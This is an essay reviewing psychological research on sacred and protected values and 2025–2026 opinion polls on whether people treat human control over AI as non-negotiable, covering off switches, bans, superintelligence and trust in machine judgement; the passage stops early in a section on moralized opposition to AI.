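# Whether people treat human control over AI and the future as non-negotiable: the evidence

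## What "non-negotiable" means and how it can be tested

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is people's power to make decisions, to override or shut down a machine, and to take back decisions they have handed over. Some arguments about the future of AI rest on the claim that people treat this power as non-negotiable, meaning that they would refuse to live under the authority of machines even if the machines governed well and everyone gained longer lives and more wealth. The claim is about what people value, so surveys, experiments and records of behavior can all count for or against it. Most of the methods for testing it come from older research unrelated to AI, in which psychologists of decision-making studied why people refuse to put a price on forests, species and human lives, and researchers studying political conflict examined the refusal to trade holy land for peace.

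A person treats human control as "non-negotiable" if they would not give it up for any benefit, however large. This is a stricter condition than thinking it important or strongly preferring it. The difference matters because disputes are often settled by compensating the side that gives something up. That can work if people would give up control for a large enough benefit, in which case the dispute is about how much to offer, but it cannot work if no benefit would be enough.

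"Human control" can mean at least four things: doing a task oneself, such as driving a car or reading an X-ray; keeping an off switch, so that a person can stop the machine and take the job back (revocable delegation); holding political authority, so that people make the laws and command the army; and deciding the long-run future, including what kinds of beings will inherit the world. A commuter may gladly let a car drive itself and still be appalled at a machine as head of government, so evidence about one kind of control does not carry over to another. The claim that people would refuse AI authority is mainly about political authority and the long-run future, so the fact that people routinely hand over everyday decisions does not refute it. The off switch also matters to the claim, because people who can dismiss an AI at will still hold much of the authority themselves.

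### Protected values, sacred values and taboo trade-offs

Decision researchers call a value protected if its holder says nobody should ever trade it for any gain. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca proposed that such values are absolute rules about actions and not judgments about results. If so, people should judge a small violation to be as bad as a large one, which is called quantity insensitivity. They should feel bound by the rule whatever others do, so that someone with a protected value for forests will not buy shares in a logging company even when the purchase changes nothing. They should also get angry when someone asks them to trade, or persuade themselves that no trade is needed. In five experiments, Baron and Spranca found that each of these properties was associated with resistance to trade-offs.

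Conflict researchers call non-negotiable values "sacred values". People hold these values as moral absolutes, and offers of money or comfort in exchange for them cause outrage. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), gives the standard definition of a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods. Exchanging a sacred value for an ordinary good is a taboo trade-off. Tetlock calls a choice between two conflicting sacred values tragic.

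One of their experiments shows the difference. They gave 228 people a story about a hospital director and a five-year-old boy, Johnny, who needs a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the director can save Johnny or spend the $1 million on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he has one liver and must choose between Johnny and another sick boy. Readers of the taboo version were outraged when the director kept the money (5.4 on a seven-point scale) and mostly content when he saved Johnny (2.5). Readers of the tragic version reacted mildly, and about equally, whichever boy he saved. Taking a long time to decide counted in the director's favour in the tragic version but against him in the taboo version, even if he ended up saving Johnny, with outrage at 3.4 compared with 1.5 for a quick decision. People objected to his weighing the choice at all, so anyone who holds human control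 sacred in this sense would be offended by a proposal to negotiate over it, even before hearing the terms.

What counts as taboo also depends on the community. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked members of campus political groups about selling things such as organs, votes and adoption rights. Conservatives, liberals and Marxists were outraged, while the libertarians (only 12 of them) barely minded. So it is risky to say that "people" hold something sacred, because one group may refuse to sell at any price what another would sell willingly.

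For most pairs of goods, a gain in one can make up for a loss of the other, as when money compensates for the loss of forest. If *a* is the value a person puts on one more acre and *b* the value of one more dollar, the rate of exchange is *a*/*b* dollars per acre, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) defines a protected value as one for which this rate is infinite, meaning that no amount of the other good makes up for a loss.

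If a government averages what citizens would pay to save a forest, and one citizen in a million puts an infinite value on it, the average is infinite whatever the others answer. Someone who really places an infinite value on something should also refuse a one-in-ten-million chance of losing it as firmly as a certain loss, because an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite.

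Critics reply that nobody can live like that. *Attending to Moral Values*, a review of the field by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, gives the example of a parent who says a child is worth everything but would not risk jail by breaking into a closed drug store for a thermometer. This is a good objection to treating infinite value as a quantity to maximise, but a weaker one to a rule about conduct. Someone who will never sell a vote has no duty to spend every waking hour protecting votes, and can usually keep the rule just by declining to sell. Refusing machine rule looks more like that case, at least until refusing requires a serious sacrifice.

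### Four tests of a refusal

Surveys usually measure protected values by describing an action and offering three answers: the person does not oppose it, would accept it for great enough benefits, or would not accept it however great the benefits. The last answer marks a protected value. Iliev and colleagues report that about a third of their Northwestern University students gave that answer for abortion. But anyone can tick that box in a second without giving anything up. The definition suggests four ways to find out whether the person means it.

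1. A large benefit. Does the refusal hold when the gain is specific and enormous? It is easy to reject "any benefit" in general and harder to reject a cure for malaria. It also matters whether the benefit is a gain or an escape from a loss, since, by earlier work that Baron and Leshner cite, some people who would not destroy a forest for economic gain would do so to prevent an economic loss.
2. A small violation. Does the person refuse a slight or very unlikely breach as firmly as a serious one? For human control, a slight breach might be machine authority over a single minor office, or a tiny chance that people could never take a decision back.
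3. A conflict with another sacred value. Does the person still refuse when keeping human control would cost lives, or mean breaking some other absolute rule?
4. A real cost to the person. Does the refusal hold when it means paying more, waiting longer or going without? Tetlock and colleagues themselves note that a community's declaration about a sacred value is an expressed preference, and that what people choose may belie it.

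A refusal that holds up under all four tests is fully non-negotiable. People who give way only when the value conflicts with another sacred value are ranking their absolute commitments, which is different from giving one up for money.

### Challenging the word "never"

Baron and Leshner suspected that people who call a value absolute often haven't thought very hard about it. People may agree that all apples are red without thinking of a green one. They may likewise say that no benefit could justify clearing a rainforest, without considering a cure for cancer. If so, a simple challenge should be enough to change their minds.

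In Experiment 1, Leshner interviewed 50 students for about 20 minutes each. She read out 13 situations, such as cutting all the trees in an old-growth forest, raising children's IQ by genetic engineering, or taking organs from dying patients without consent. The students said "never acceptable, no matter how great the benefits" in 57% of cases, ranging from 28% for eating tuna when the boats kill dolphins to 90% for a company dumping trash in a river. Leshner then suggested that some of these answers might not be truly protected, asked the students to think of benefits that would make each action acceptable, and invited them to change their answers. They thought of a counterexample for 53% of their refusals but changed only about 10% of them.

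Baron and Leshner give that last figure too little weight. In their abstract they call protected values "labile and amenable to challenge", and later "strong opinions, weakly held". But in Experiment 1, students stood by nine in ten of their refusals when directly asked to reconsider. They were interviewed face to face by one of the researchers, whom half of them already knew, and I would expect that setting, if anything, to make people more obliging.

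Many students named an exception but still said "never". This makes more sense if "never" is a rule that people intend to keep while knowing that hard cases exist than if it is a claim about every possible case.

The case that protected values change easily has to rest on the later experiments, whose results on the question of large benefits are mixed. In Experiment 2, 50 people answering online were given milder options, such as saying that the action is wrong as a rule but open to exceptions. They still chose "I cannot imagine any situations in which this is acceptable" 38% of the time. Experiment 3 combined the milder options with a challenge. People dropped the refusal 40% of the time when they found a counterexample, against 5% when they found none. But they found one for only about a third of the values challenged, and some answers on unchallenged items shifted toward refusal. Overall,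 protected values went from 57% to 54%, which is not a significant change.

Experiment 4 gives the best evidence for the sceptical view. When researchers challenged people on half the items, refusals on those items fell from 48% to 34%, while refusals on the other half barely changed (46% and 47%). When people who had started with a refusal did name an acceptable trade, 20 of their answers exchanged like for like, such as species for more species, and only 9 exchanged the thing for something of another kind. Like-for-like answers don't show that people would accept other trades, since someone who would sacrifice one forest to save ten may still refuse to sell a forest. Baron and Leshner warn, however, that earlier questions in the same survey may have put like-for-like trades in people's minds.

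Experiment 5 examined conflicts between protected values. Participants imagined being President of the United States and having to choose between cuts to two programmes, such as famine relief and cancer surgery for the poor. They resolved conflicts between two protected programmes much as they resolved conflicts between two ordinary ones, giving one programme priority in 53% of the protected conflicts and 57% of the ordinary ones. In about two-thirds of the protected conflicts, they saw nothing immoral in cutting either programme. They were also more inclined to say that protected conflicts can always be avoided (23% against 12% for ordinary ones), which fits Baron and Spranca's prediction of wishful thinking. These results need some caution because the researchers used looser criteria for protected values here than elsewhere, to get enough conflicts to study.

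The strongest evidence against absolute values comes from small violations. In Experiment 6, 49 people played a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a stomach ache in one in a million people who ate it to the extinction of several species, and the largest benefit was halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. People counted as having a protected value if they said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or not even then. The table gives the share of cases in which people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

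| Chance of the harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Approval rises steadily as the risk shrinks, whereas the right-hand column would contain only zeros if people placed infinite value on what they were protecting. But their commitment is not weak, since in 57% of the protected cases they still turned down a certain benefit to avoid a one-in-ten-million risk.

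People might treat a tiny probability as zero, so Experiment 7 also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125, across ten issues such as an illegal act of discrimination or the loss of a language. People with protected values responded to the amount about as much as people without them. When the risk was one in ten million of a single occurrence, those with protected values allowed the action more than half the time, although they had said they would allow it only if there was no chance of harm. This is strong evidence that people mostly do not mean "no matter how small", as Baron and Leshner argue. Baron and Leshner also caution that a value that yields may do so only for a very large benefit, and that their results do not predict behaviour.

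A small follow-up, Poliquin's *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, is consistent with Experiment 1. Poliquin gave 76 people concrete trades to make, such as jobs at a factory against species in a river, and they were willing to trade about 10% of their protected values. The figure was 17% when people had to accept or reject a given trade, but only 3% when they had to name their own terms and could enter a code for "never acceptable". Poliquin suggests that the code reminded people of their values. A survey that lists "never" as an answer may well find more absolutists than one that makes people reject each offer in turn.

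Wording matters even more for the small-violation test. Iliev and colleagues describe experiments that put the same comparison in two ways. People with protected values distinguished the amounts in only 38% of cases when asked whether one bad act is less wrong than two, but in 84% when asked whether two are worse than one. With the second wording, they did so more often than people without such values. Iliev and colleagues attribute the difference to the first wording drawing attention to the act and the second to the damage. Other evidence suggests that protected values are less flexible. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin found that describing outcomes as gains or losses swayed people with few protected values about the environment but not people with strong ones. Because wording can change some people's answers, a single question about human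 control is weak evidence of whether someone is an absolutist.

### Offering a price for sacred land

The people in these experiments were mostly students and internet volunteers with little at stake in the wheat or the tuna. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of people whose lives the issue had shaped: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with the Islamist groups Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed the compromises on offer. Some also ruled out any trade, however great the benefit to their people, and the researchers called them moral absolutists. These absolutists made up 46% of the settlers (on giving up land), 54% of the students (on both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return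 to former homes in Israel) and more than 80% of the refugees (on the right of return).

Each participant then reacted to one randomly chosen version of a hypothetical peace deal. The basic version asked for the painful concession in exchange for peace. In one deal shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, and a Jewish and a Palestinian state would exist side by side. The sweetened version added a material benefit, in this case $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The symbolic version instead added a concession from the other side on something it held sacred. In this case, the Palestinians would renounce their right of return. The researchers measured anger, disgust and support for violent opposition.

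Adding a benefit to the deal reduced opposition among participants who were not absolutists, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. The pattern was the same when the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free of the fear of attack, which one version promised to settlers and another to refugees. Resentment at being bought with money therefore does not seem to fully explain the absolutists' reaction. This matters for AI because the generous terms people imagine from a benevolent machine ruler are much more like peace and prosperity than like money.

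The symbolic concession had the opposite effect. Among absolutist students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half when Israel made a symbolic concession. Among absolutist settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by three quarters. The concessions did not make people think the deal was more likely to succeed, so greater optimism about the deal does not explain the change. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2011) later reported in *Psychology out of the Laboratory* that the concession seems to work by reducing humiliation.

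The same account lists replications of the finding that incentives backfire among Indonesian students at religious schools, among Muslims in India over Kashmir and Hindus over the Babri Mosque, and among Iranians who regard their country's nuclear programme as sacred. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes the Iranian study, in which one deal included a $40 billion payment to Iran. Those who held the programme sacred expressed less support for the deal and more anger when it included the payment.

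This evidence is limited because the deals were hypothetical and being less angry at a deal is not the same as agreeing to it. The 2007 experiments also compared deals only with and without a sweetener, without varying its size, so they don't rule out that a large enough one would work. A separate survey of Palestinians did vary the amount. It asked whether it was acceptable for the family of a "martyr" to take 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 dinars in compensation, and people found larger sums less acceptable.

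Political leaders reacted much like their publics, except that they saw a symbolic concession as a first step toward material bargaining rather than a substitute for it. Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, put similar trades to senior figures on both sides. Musa Abu Marzouk of Hamas rejected peace without a right of return, and rejected it more emphatically when the offer included substantial American aid for rebuilding. He said an Israeli apology would be important, "but only as a beginning", since Palestinians had also lost houses and land. Similarly, in 1951 the new state of Israel badly needed money from West Germany but would not discuss any sum until Germany had publicly expressed contrition.

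It is hard to see how this remedy would transfer to AI, because it depends on the other side giving up something it also holds sacred. It is unclear what sacred thing a machine, or the company that owns it, could give up.

### Are sacred values only "pseudo-sacred"?

Tetlock answers that many sacred values are pseudo-sacred. People say they will never trade a value away, then compromise when holding out would mean giving up too much, or when someone shows them a respectable way to do it. *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) argues that people cannot fund every sacred cause without limit, so they must defer less to such values as the stakes rise. Their choices then inevitably imply a price, which economists call a shadow price. A health service that funds one treatment and not another, for example, has put a figure on a life. According to Gibson's *Making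 Sense of the Sacred*, some negotiators go further and deny that sacred values exist at all, believing that the right incentive will always work.

Tetlock's own study of markets in human organs gave firm opponents a respectable reason to change their minds by revising the proposal to meet their objections. Sales would go ahead only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, the poor would get help to buy a transplant, and nobody would have to sell out of desperation. Iliev and colleagues report that 40% of those who had held the ban sacred changed their minds. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Tetlock and Taboo*, stresses the 60% who remained opposed even after the researchers had "stacked the deck". Many people who said "never" were objecting to unfairness and exploitation, and meeting those objections changed their minds when a bigger payment could not have. The larger group either opposed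 the markets unconditionally or had objections that Tetlock's revisions did not address.

Ginges and colleagues reply that the pseudo-sacred view came from laboratory work, mainly with North American students and unrealistic scenarios, and that real absolutists behave differently. That is a fair criticism, but the peace-deal experiments do not test Tetlock's claim, which is about what happens when people lose something by holding out. The settlers and refugees had a great deal at stake in the issue, but their answers had no consequences for them because the billion dollars was hypothetical.

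The two research programmes disagree less than they seem to. Baron and Leshner asked people to think of their own reasons for an exception, and most of those reasons concerned other lives or other species. Ginges and colleagues had someone else offer a benefit, and absolutists took it as an insult. In both, people were more willing to compromise for another moral claim than for a payment. If someone holds human control sacred, we would expect them to reject an offer of riches, but the argument that a machine would save a great many children might move them. When opponents of AI say that no benefit would ever move them, that isn't enough to show whether they are absolutists of this kind.

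Evidence about real sacrifices is the scarcest. Atran and Axelrod cite the Lakota Sioux, an impoverished people who have angrily resisted hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills, which the United States has claimed since 1877. The Sioux say that their claim to the land is a claim to their identity as a people. An economist can always answer that they are holding out for something they want more, such as honour. Atran and Axelrod object that this answer can explain any refusal after the fact but cannot predict one. Even if the economist is right, the offer of real money did not persuade the Sioux to give up their claim.

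## What polls say about keeping humans in control

Large majorities of Americans, across parties and age groups, tell pollsters that humans should stay in control of AI. Most of the time, pollsters ask only whether people agree with a safeguard and don't mention any downsides it might have, so the answers are weak evidence about whether people would give up control for a large enough benefit. A few pollsters have instead made people choose between two policies, and the results depend a great deal on which policies they offered.

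### Support for an off switch

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Of those surveyed, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, 84% wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they control it. No more than 8% disagreed with any one of these positions.

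The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording of the statements. Respondents said whether they agreed that there "should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", and that AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" control over them. The statement about Congress combined two claims, that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" as they become more powerful, and that "Congress should ensure this risk is addressed". The table gives the share who agreed.

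| Statement | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | 86% | 88% | 83% | 86% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 94% |
| Congress should address loss of control | 84% | 87% | 82% | 82% | 77% | 85% | 80% | 89% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 82% | 84% | 83% | 79% | 76% | 75% | 83% | 91% |

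Democrats and Republicans differ by five points at most, although 81% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats in the same sample approved of Donald Trump as president. Views differ more by age. In the AI Policy Institute's detailed tables (2026), 13% of voters under 35 disagreed with having an off switch, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over.

The age gap may come more from the sample than from a real difference in the country. The respondents came from online panels that people sign up to join, and the older ones were also much more worried about AI in general (73%, against 41% of the youngest). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center that used a randomly recruited panel, found the opposite pattern. In summer 2026, 47% of its adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the United States, against 30% of those 65 and over.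 The two surveys asked different questions, but I wouldn't rely much on the age gap.

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit, wrote the questions, reviewed them internally and ran the survey itself. In 2023 it paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its earlier questions, and it says the results were close.

### Agreement without a cost

An off switch sounds like it would require no sacrifice. The question did not specify the kind of switch, who would control it, or what people might have to give up for it, such as a cheaper service or a medicine that arrives years sooner. The AI Policy Institute's statements therefore apply none of the four tests of a refusal.

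People can also express alarming opinions about AI without acting on them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in May and June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction put other issues first. Some may feel that politics can do nothing about it, but it is hard to believe they all meant "likely" literally.

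The agree/disagree format adds to the problem, because people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults, 52% of respondents who work in AI supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, but even more supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both. The statement about Congress makes agreement even easier by presenting the risk as a fact. Someone who doubts the risk but would like Congress to look into it cannot answer accurately.

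A forced-choice question, which makes people pick between two positions, removes some of this pull. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, tried both formats in a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters. In its *AI Principles* (2026), 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI and choose what to delegate to it. When a forced-choice question set human control against the argument that compulsory oversight slows progress and blocks useful systems, 77% chose human control and 11% chose more independence for AI.

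Naming a drawback changed few answers, which is the best sign in these polls that people mean what they say. But the drawback was "slower progress", which is mild and much easier to accept than going without a particular cure. The statement for human control also included things few people would reject, such as honesty from companies about what their AI can do. And because it left people free to decide what to delegate, it would suit someone happy to hand over almost everything as long as they could take it back.

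In the same poll, people were less sure when the questions were not about shutting AI down. Most people (83%) agreed with giving operators a way to shut down powerful systems promptly, and 14% were unsure. Fewer (72%) agreed with the principle that AI must not severely limit humanity's options or irreversibly reduce its say over its future, and 21% were unsure. Of all the questions in these polls, the one about that principle comes closest to addressing control over the long-run future.

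People who object to a use of AI in general can also soften their view when given a specific example with a benefit. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (May 2026), respondents were mostly sceptical of AI in war in general, but a plurality supported the US military's use of AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, at a speed the question described as impossible without AI. The question didn't specify who gave the orders, so this result doesn't mean they approved of letting a machine decide whom to kill.

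People who agree with the statement about smarter-than-human AI want companies to wait "until" they can control it. They are setting a condition for building such AI, not refusing it, and would presumably drop their objection once companies met the condition. Their answer is consistent with either an absolute refusal of AI that nobody controls or just a preference for caution.

### When safeguards are the alternative to a ban

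The AI Policy Institute also asked forced-choice questions about policy, and these show how much an apparently hard line can depend on the alternative.

| Choice between | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safeguards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory safeguards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
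| No new local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| No new local data centres, or data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% | 15% |

The ban would have made it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until research proved it safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by a wide margin, but preferred mandatory safeguards to the ban by three to one. The whole sample answered both questions, so at least two-thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation dropped it when the alternative was safeguards. Support for the ban fell from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans. The AI Policy Institute interprets this more as a rejection of having no rules than as a call for prohibition, and I think that is right.

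Support for an off switch was strongest among older voters, but they were no more in favor of a ban than younger voters. Between 19% and 24% of each age group preferred the ban to safeguards.

The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a similar pattern for data centres. Support for keeping them out fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards. This is weaker evidence about human control, because people may object to a data centre for local reasons such as electricity bills. The safeguards could also include retraining for workers, so some people may have changed their answer out of concern for jobs.

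These results show that voters are flexible about how human control is secured, not that they would give it up. The safeguards that were more popular than the ban required companies to stop AI "from evading human control", so people who gave up the ban still got human control, at least on paper. To test whether people would give up control itself, a pollster would have to offer something harder to turn down, such as an AI that nobody could switch off but that would end most cancers.

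Even support for government oversight, a milder demand, varies with the wording. It ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, and the AI Policy Institute acknowledges on its website that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question."

### The people who say "never"

The Future of Life Institute had asked about superhuman AI in the autumn of 2025, in the national poll that Bryson Gillette carried out. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the headline result as 64% against developing superhuman AI before it is safe and controllable, or at all. That figure combines two different views. The news site Transformer, in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, separates them: 34% would allow superhuman AI once someone had confirmed that people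 could control it and make it safe, and 30% thought nobody should ever develop it. (Transformer discloses that the Future of Life Institute gives money to its publisher.)

The 30% come closest to an absolute refusal, and they answered with some knowledge of the benefits. According to Bryson Gillette, respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, and better than human-led institutions at coordinating global systems. In the same survey, 67% said solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop such AI, and 58% said the same of ending disease, ageing and death. Another 22% called the latter a bad reason, which suggests that for some people a bigger benefit of this kind would not make them more willing to see it developed.

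But people may say "never" for different reasons. Two-thirds of respondents (66%) counted possible human extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Someone who says "never" for that reason might change their mind if they came to believe the AI was safe. Almost as many (65%) counted the replacement of human decision-making as a good reason. That worry is closer to a demand for control as such, but respondents were not asked whether it would outweigh the benefits.

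The 34% who set a condition could also include people who treat human control as non-negotiable. Someone who would accept superhuman AI only under human command may be as unwilling to live under its authority as someone who wants no such AI at all. The 30% figure therefore measures opposition to building the technology, and the share of people who treat human control as non-negotiable could be higher or lower.

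People do refuse more often when the AI is more powerful. For "expert-level" AI, which the poll described as matching skilled human experts across many tasks, only 17% said "never", while 40% wanted a halt until developers could show it was controllable and safe.

Campaigners have sometimes overstated public opposition to superintelligence. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone except the 5% who wanted development as fast as possible, so it includes about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes and 16% whose views the pollsters classed as ambiguous. The public statement that accompanied the poll called for a prohibition only until there is scientific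 consensus on safety and strong public support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

A University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025 asked a question closer to the standard test for a protected value. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26.5% agreed with the statement "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence," 49.5% disagreed, and the rest took neither side. Only 7.1% agreed strongly. The university supported the work with funding from the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute for Research.

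This statement is about creating AI at all, and the survey's description of AI included apps that recommend music. Calling the creation of AI wrong whatever the benefits is odd when so many people already use it, so the 7.1% may be a better measure of firm conviction than the 26.5%.

A much larger share, 59.4%, agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should never be crossed". Despite its absolute wording, this statement is a prediction about AI, and people can agree with it without being willing to give AI up. It also doesn't specify the boundaries, which may have nothing to do with who is in charge. Nearly two-thirds (65.9%) agreed that AI would allow humanity to push beyond its current limits, so at least a quarter of the sample agreed with both statements. Only 24% agreed that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong, so many people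 evidently expect AI to go too far without regarding it as forbidden.

### Distrust of machine judgement

Someone who rejects machine authority may object to it on principle or may think the machine would do the job badly. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens about AI's abilities between March 31 and April 2. Only 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. By comparison, 47% trusted it to provide accurate information.

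Respondents did not expect AI to improve much either. Asked to compare it with professionals at making complex ethical decisions, 58% said it was worse now and 56% thought it would still be worse in ten years. The figures were 57% and 52% for judging court cases, and 47% and 44% for writing legislation. Of the tasks covered in these polls, judging cases and writing legislation are the closest to political authority.

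This makes it hard to infer a firm value from the poll results. If most people think a machine would make worse laws and worse moral choices, they can reject machine government for practical reasons. We can't tell from their answers what they would say about a machine they believed was wiser than any parliament. Low trust also doesn't prove that control is negotiable, since a person may both doubt the machine and object to its rule on principle.

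### Do attitudes change with events?

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) compare public opinion in Switzerland before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Through the polling firm gfs Bern, they questioned 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Respondents chose how much control a person should have over each of seven kinds of decision: detecting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job applicants to interview, stopping a medical treatment and releasing prisoners. The table shows the average across all seven.

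| Preferred arrangement | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 8% | 7% |
| AI decides, and a person checks and can intervene | 30% | 26% |
| A person decides, with advice from AI | 42% | 41% |
| Only a person decides, without AI | 18% | 26% |

The share who found AI decisions "not acceptable at all" also rose, from 24% to 30%, after AI became widely known. In both years, though, about two-thirds or more wanted people and machines to work together. Views varied greatly with the decision. In 2023, about 40% wanted only humans to make high-stakes decisions such as releasing a prisoner, while around 40% found AI entirely acceptable for detecting fake news.

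The two waves interviewed different people, so we can't tell who changed their mind, and other events in those 17 months may have affected the answers. The researchers also told respondents to ignore "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The survey therefore covers everyday and institutional decisions and provides little evidence about attitudes to rule by machines. It is also the only one of these polls from outside the United States. Baumann and colleagues mention a British survey, conducted before the boom, in which people saw more benefit than cause for concern, but it asked about much more general uses of AI.

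Americans became more concerned about AI at about the same time, and opinion then settled. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked for several years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by the following summer. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, through June 2026, even as AI became far more capable.

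Other measures have been less steady. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a research project with Bentley University, the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 36% to 47% between 2025 and 2026. From 2023 to 2026, Americans became less likely to say that AI does worse than people at driving or giving medical advice. Distrust did not ease overall as opinions of AI's abilities improved, which suggests that it doesn't come only from doubts about them.

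The best evidence on how individuals' views change comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed the same 1,241 people in early 2026 and again that summer. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed (65% and 68%), but opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61% in four months. People's answers about data centres correlated at 0.55 between the two rounds, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Strong feelings about a particular project can evidently form quickly even when the general wish for more regulation is stable.

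Some people may hold human control sacred even though the polls have changed, because new things can become sacred. Some Iranians, for example, feel that way about their country's nuclear programme. But people who reached their view in the past year or two have had little chance to find out whether they would stick to it if it meant giving something up.

Polls from autumn 2026 show the same broad demand for control, but limited support for stopping AI altogether. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Eight in ten also wanted it to prioritise protecting American workers, so respondents did not have to rank the two. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) carried the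 Associated Press story on the same poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a Bryson Gillette study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

Some people worry more about humans misusing AI than about losing control to a machine. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said the results showed that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Keeping humans in control would not prevent this kind of harm, and people who fear it may care more about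 which humans are in control.

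## Opponents of AI who say no benefit would change their minds

Some opponents of AI say they would still oppose it even if it proved safe and useful. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Côté and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure how common this is and whether it affects what people do. The researchers asked Americans about uses of AI such as art, companionship and legal work. These uses are far from political authority, so the results show how absolute people can be about AI but are only indirect evidence of their views on who should govern.

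In the first of their four studies, the researchers measured moral language in about 70,000 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. The level for AI was similar to the levels for genetically modified organisms and vaccines, two technologies known for attracting moral opposition. According to another abstract of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, moral language surged after the launches of the image generator DALL-E and of ChatGPT.

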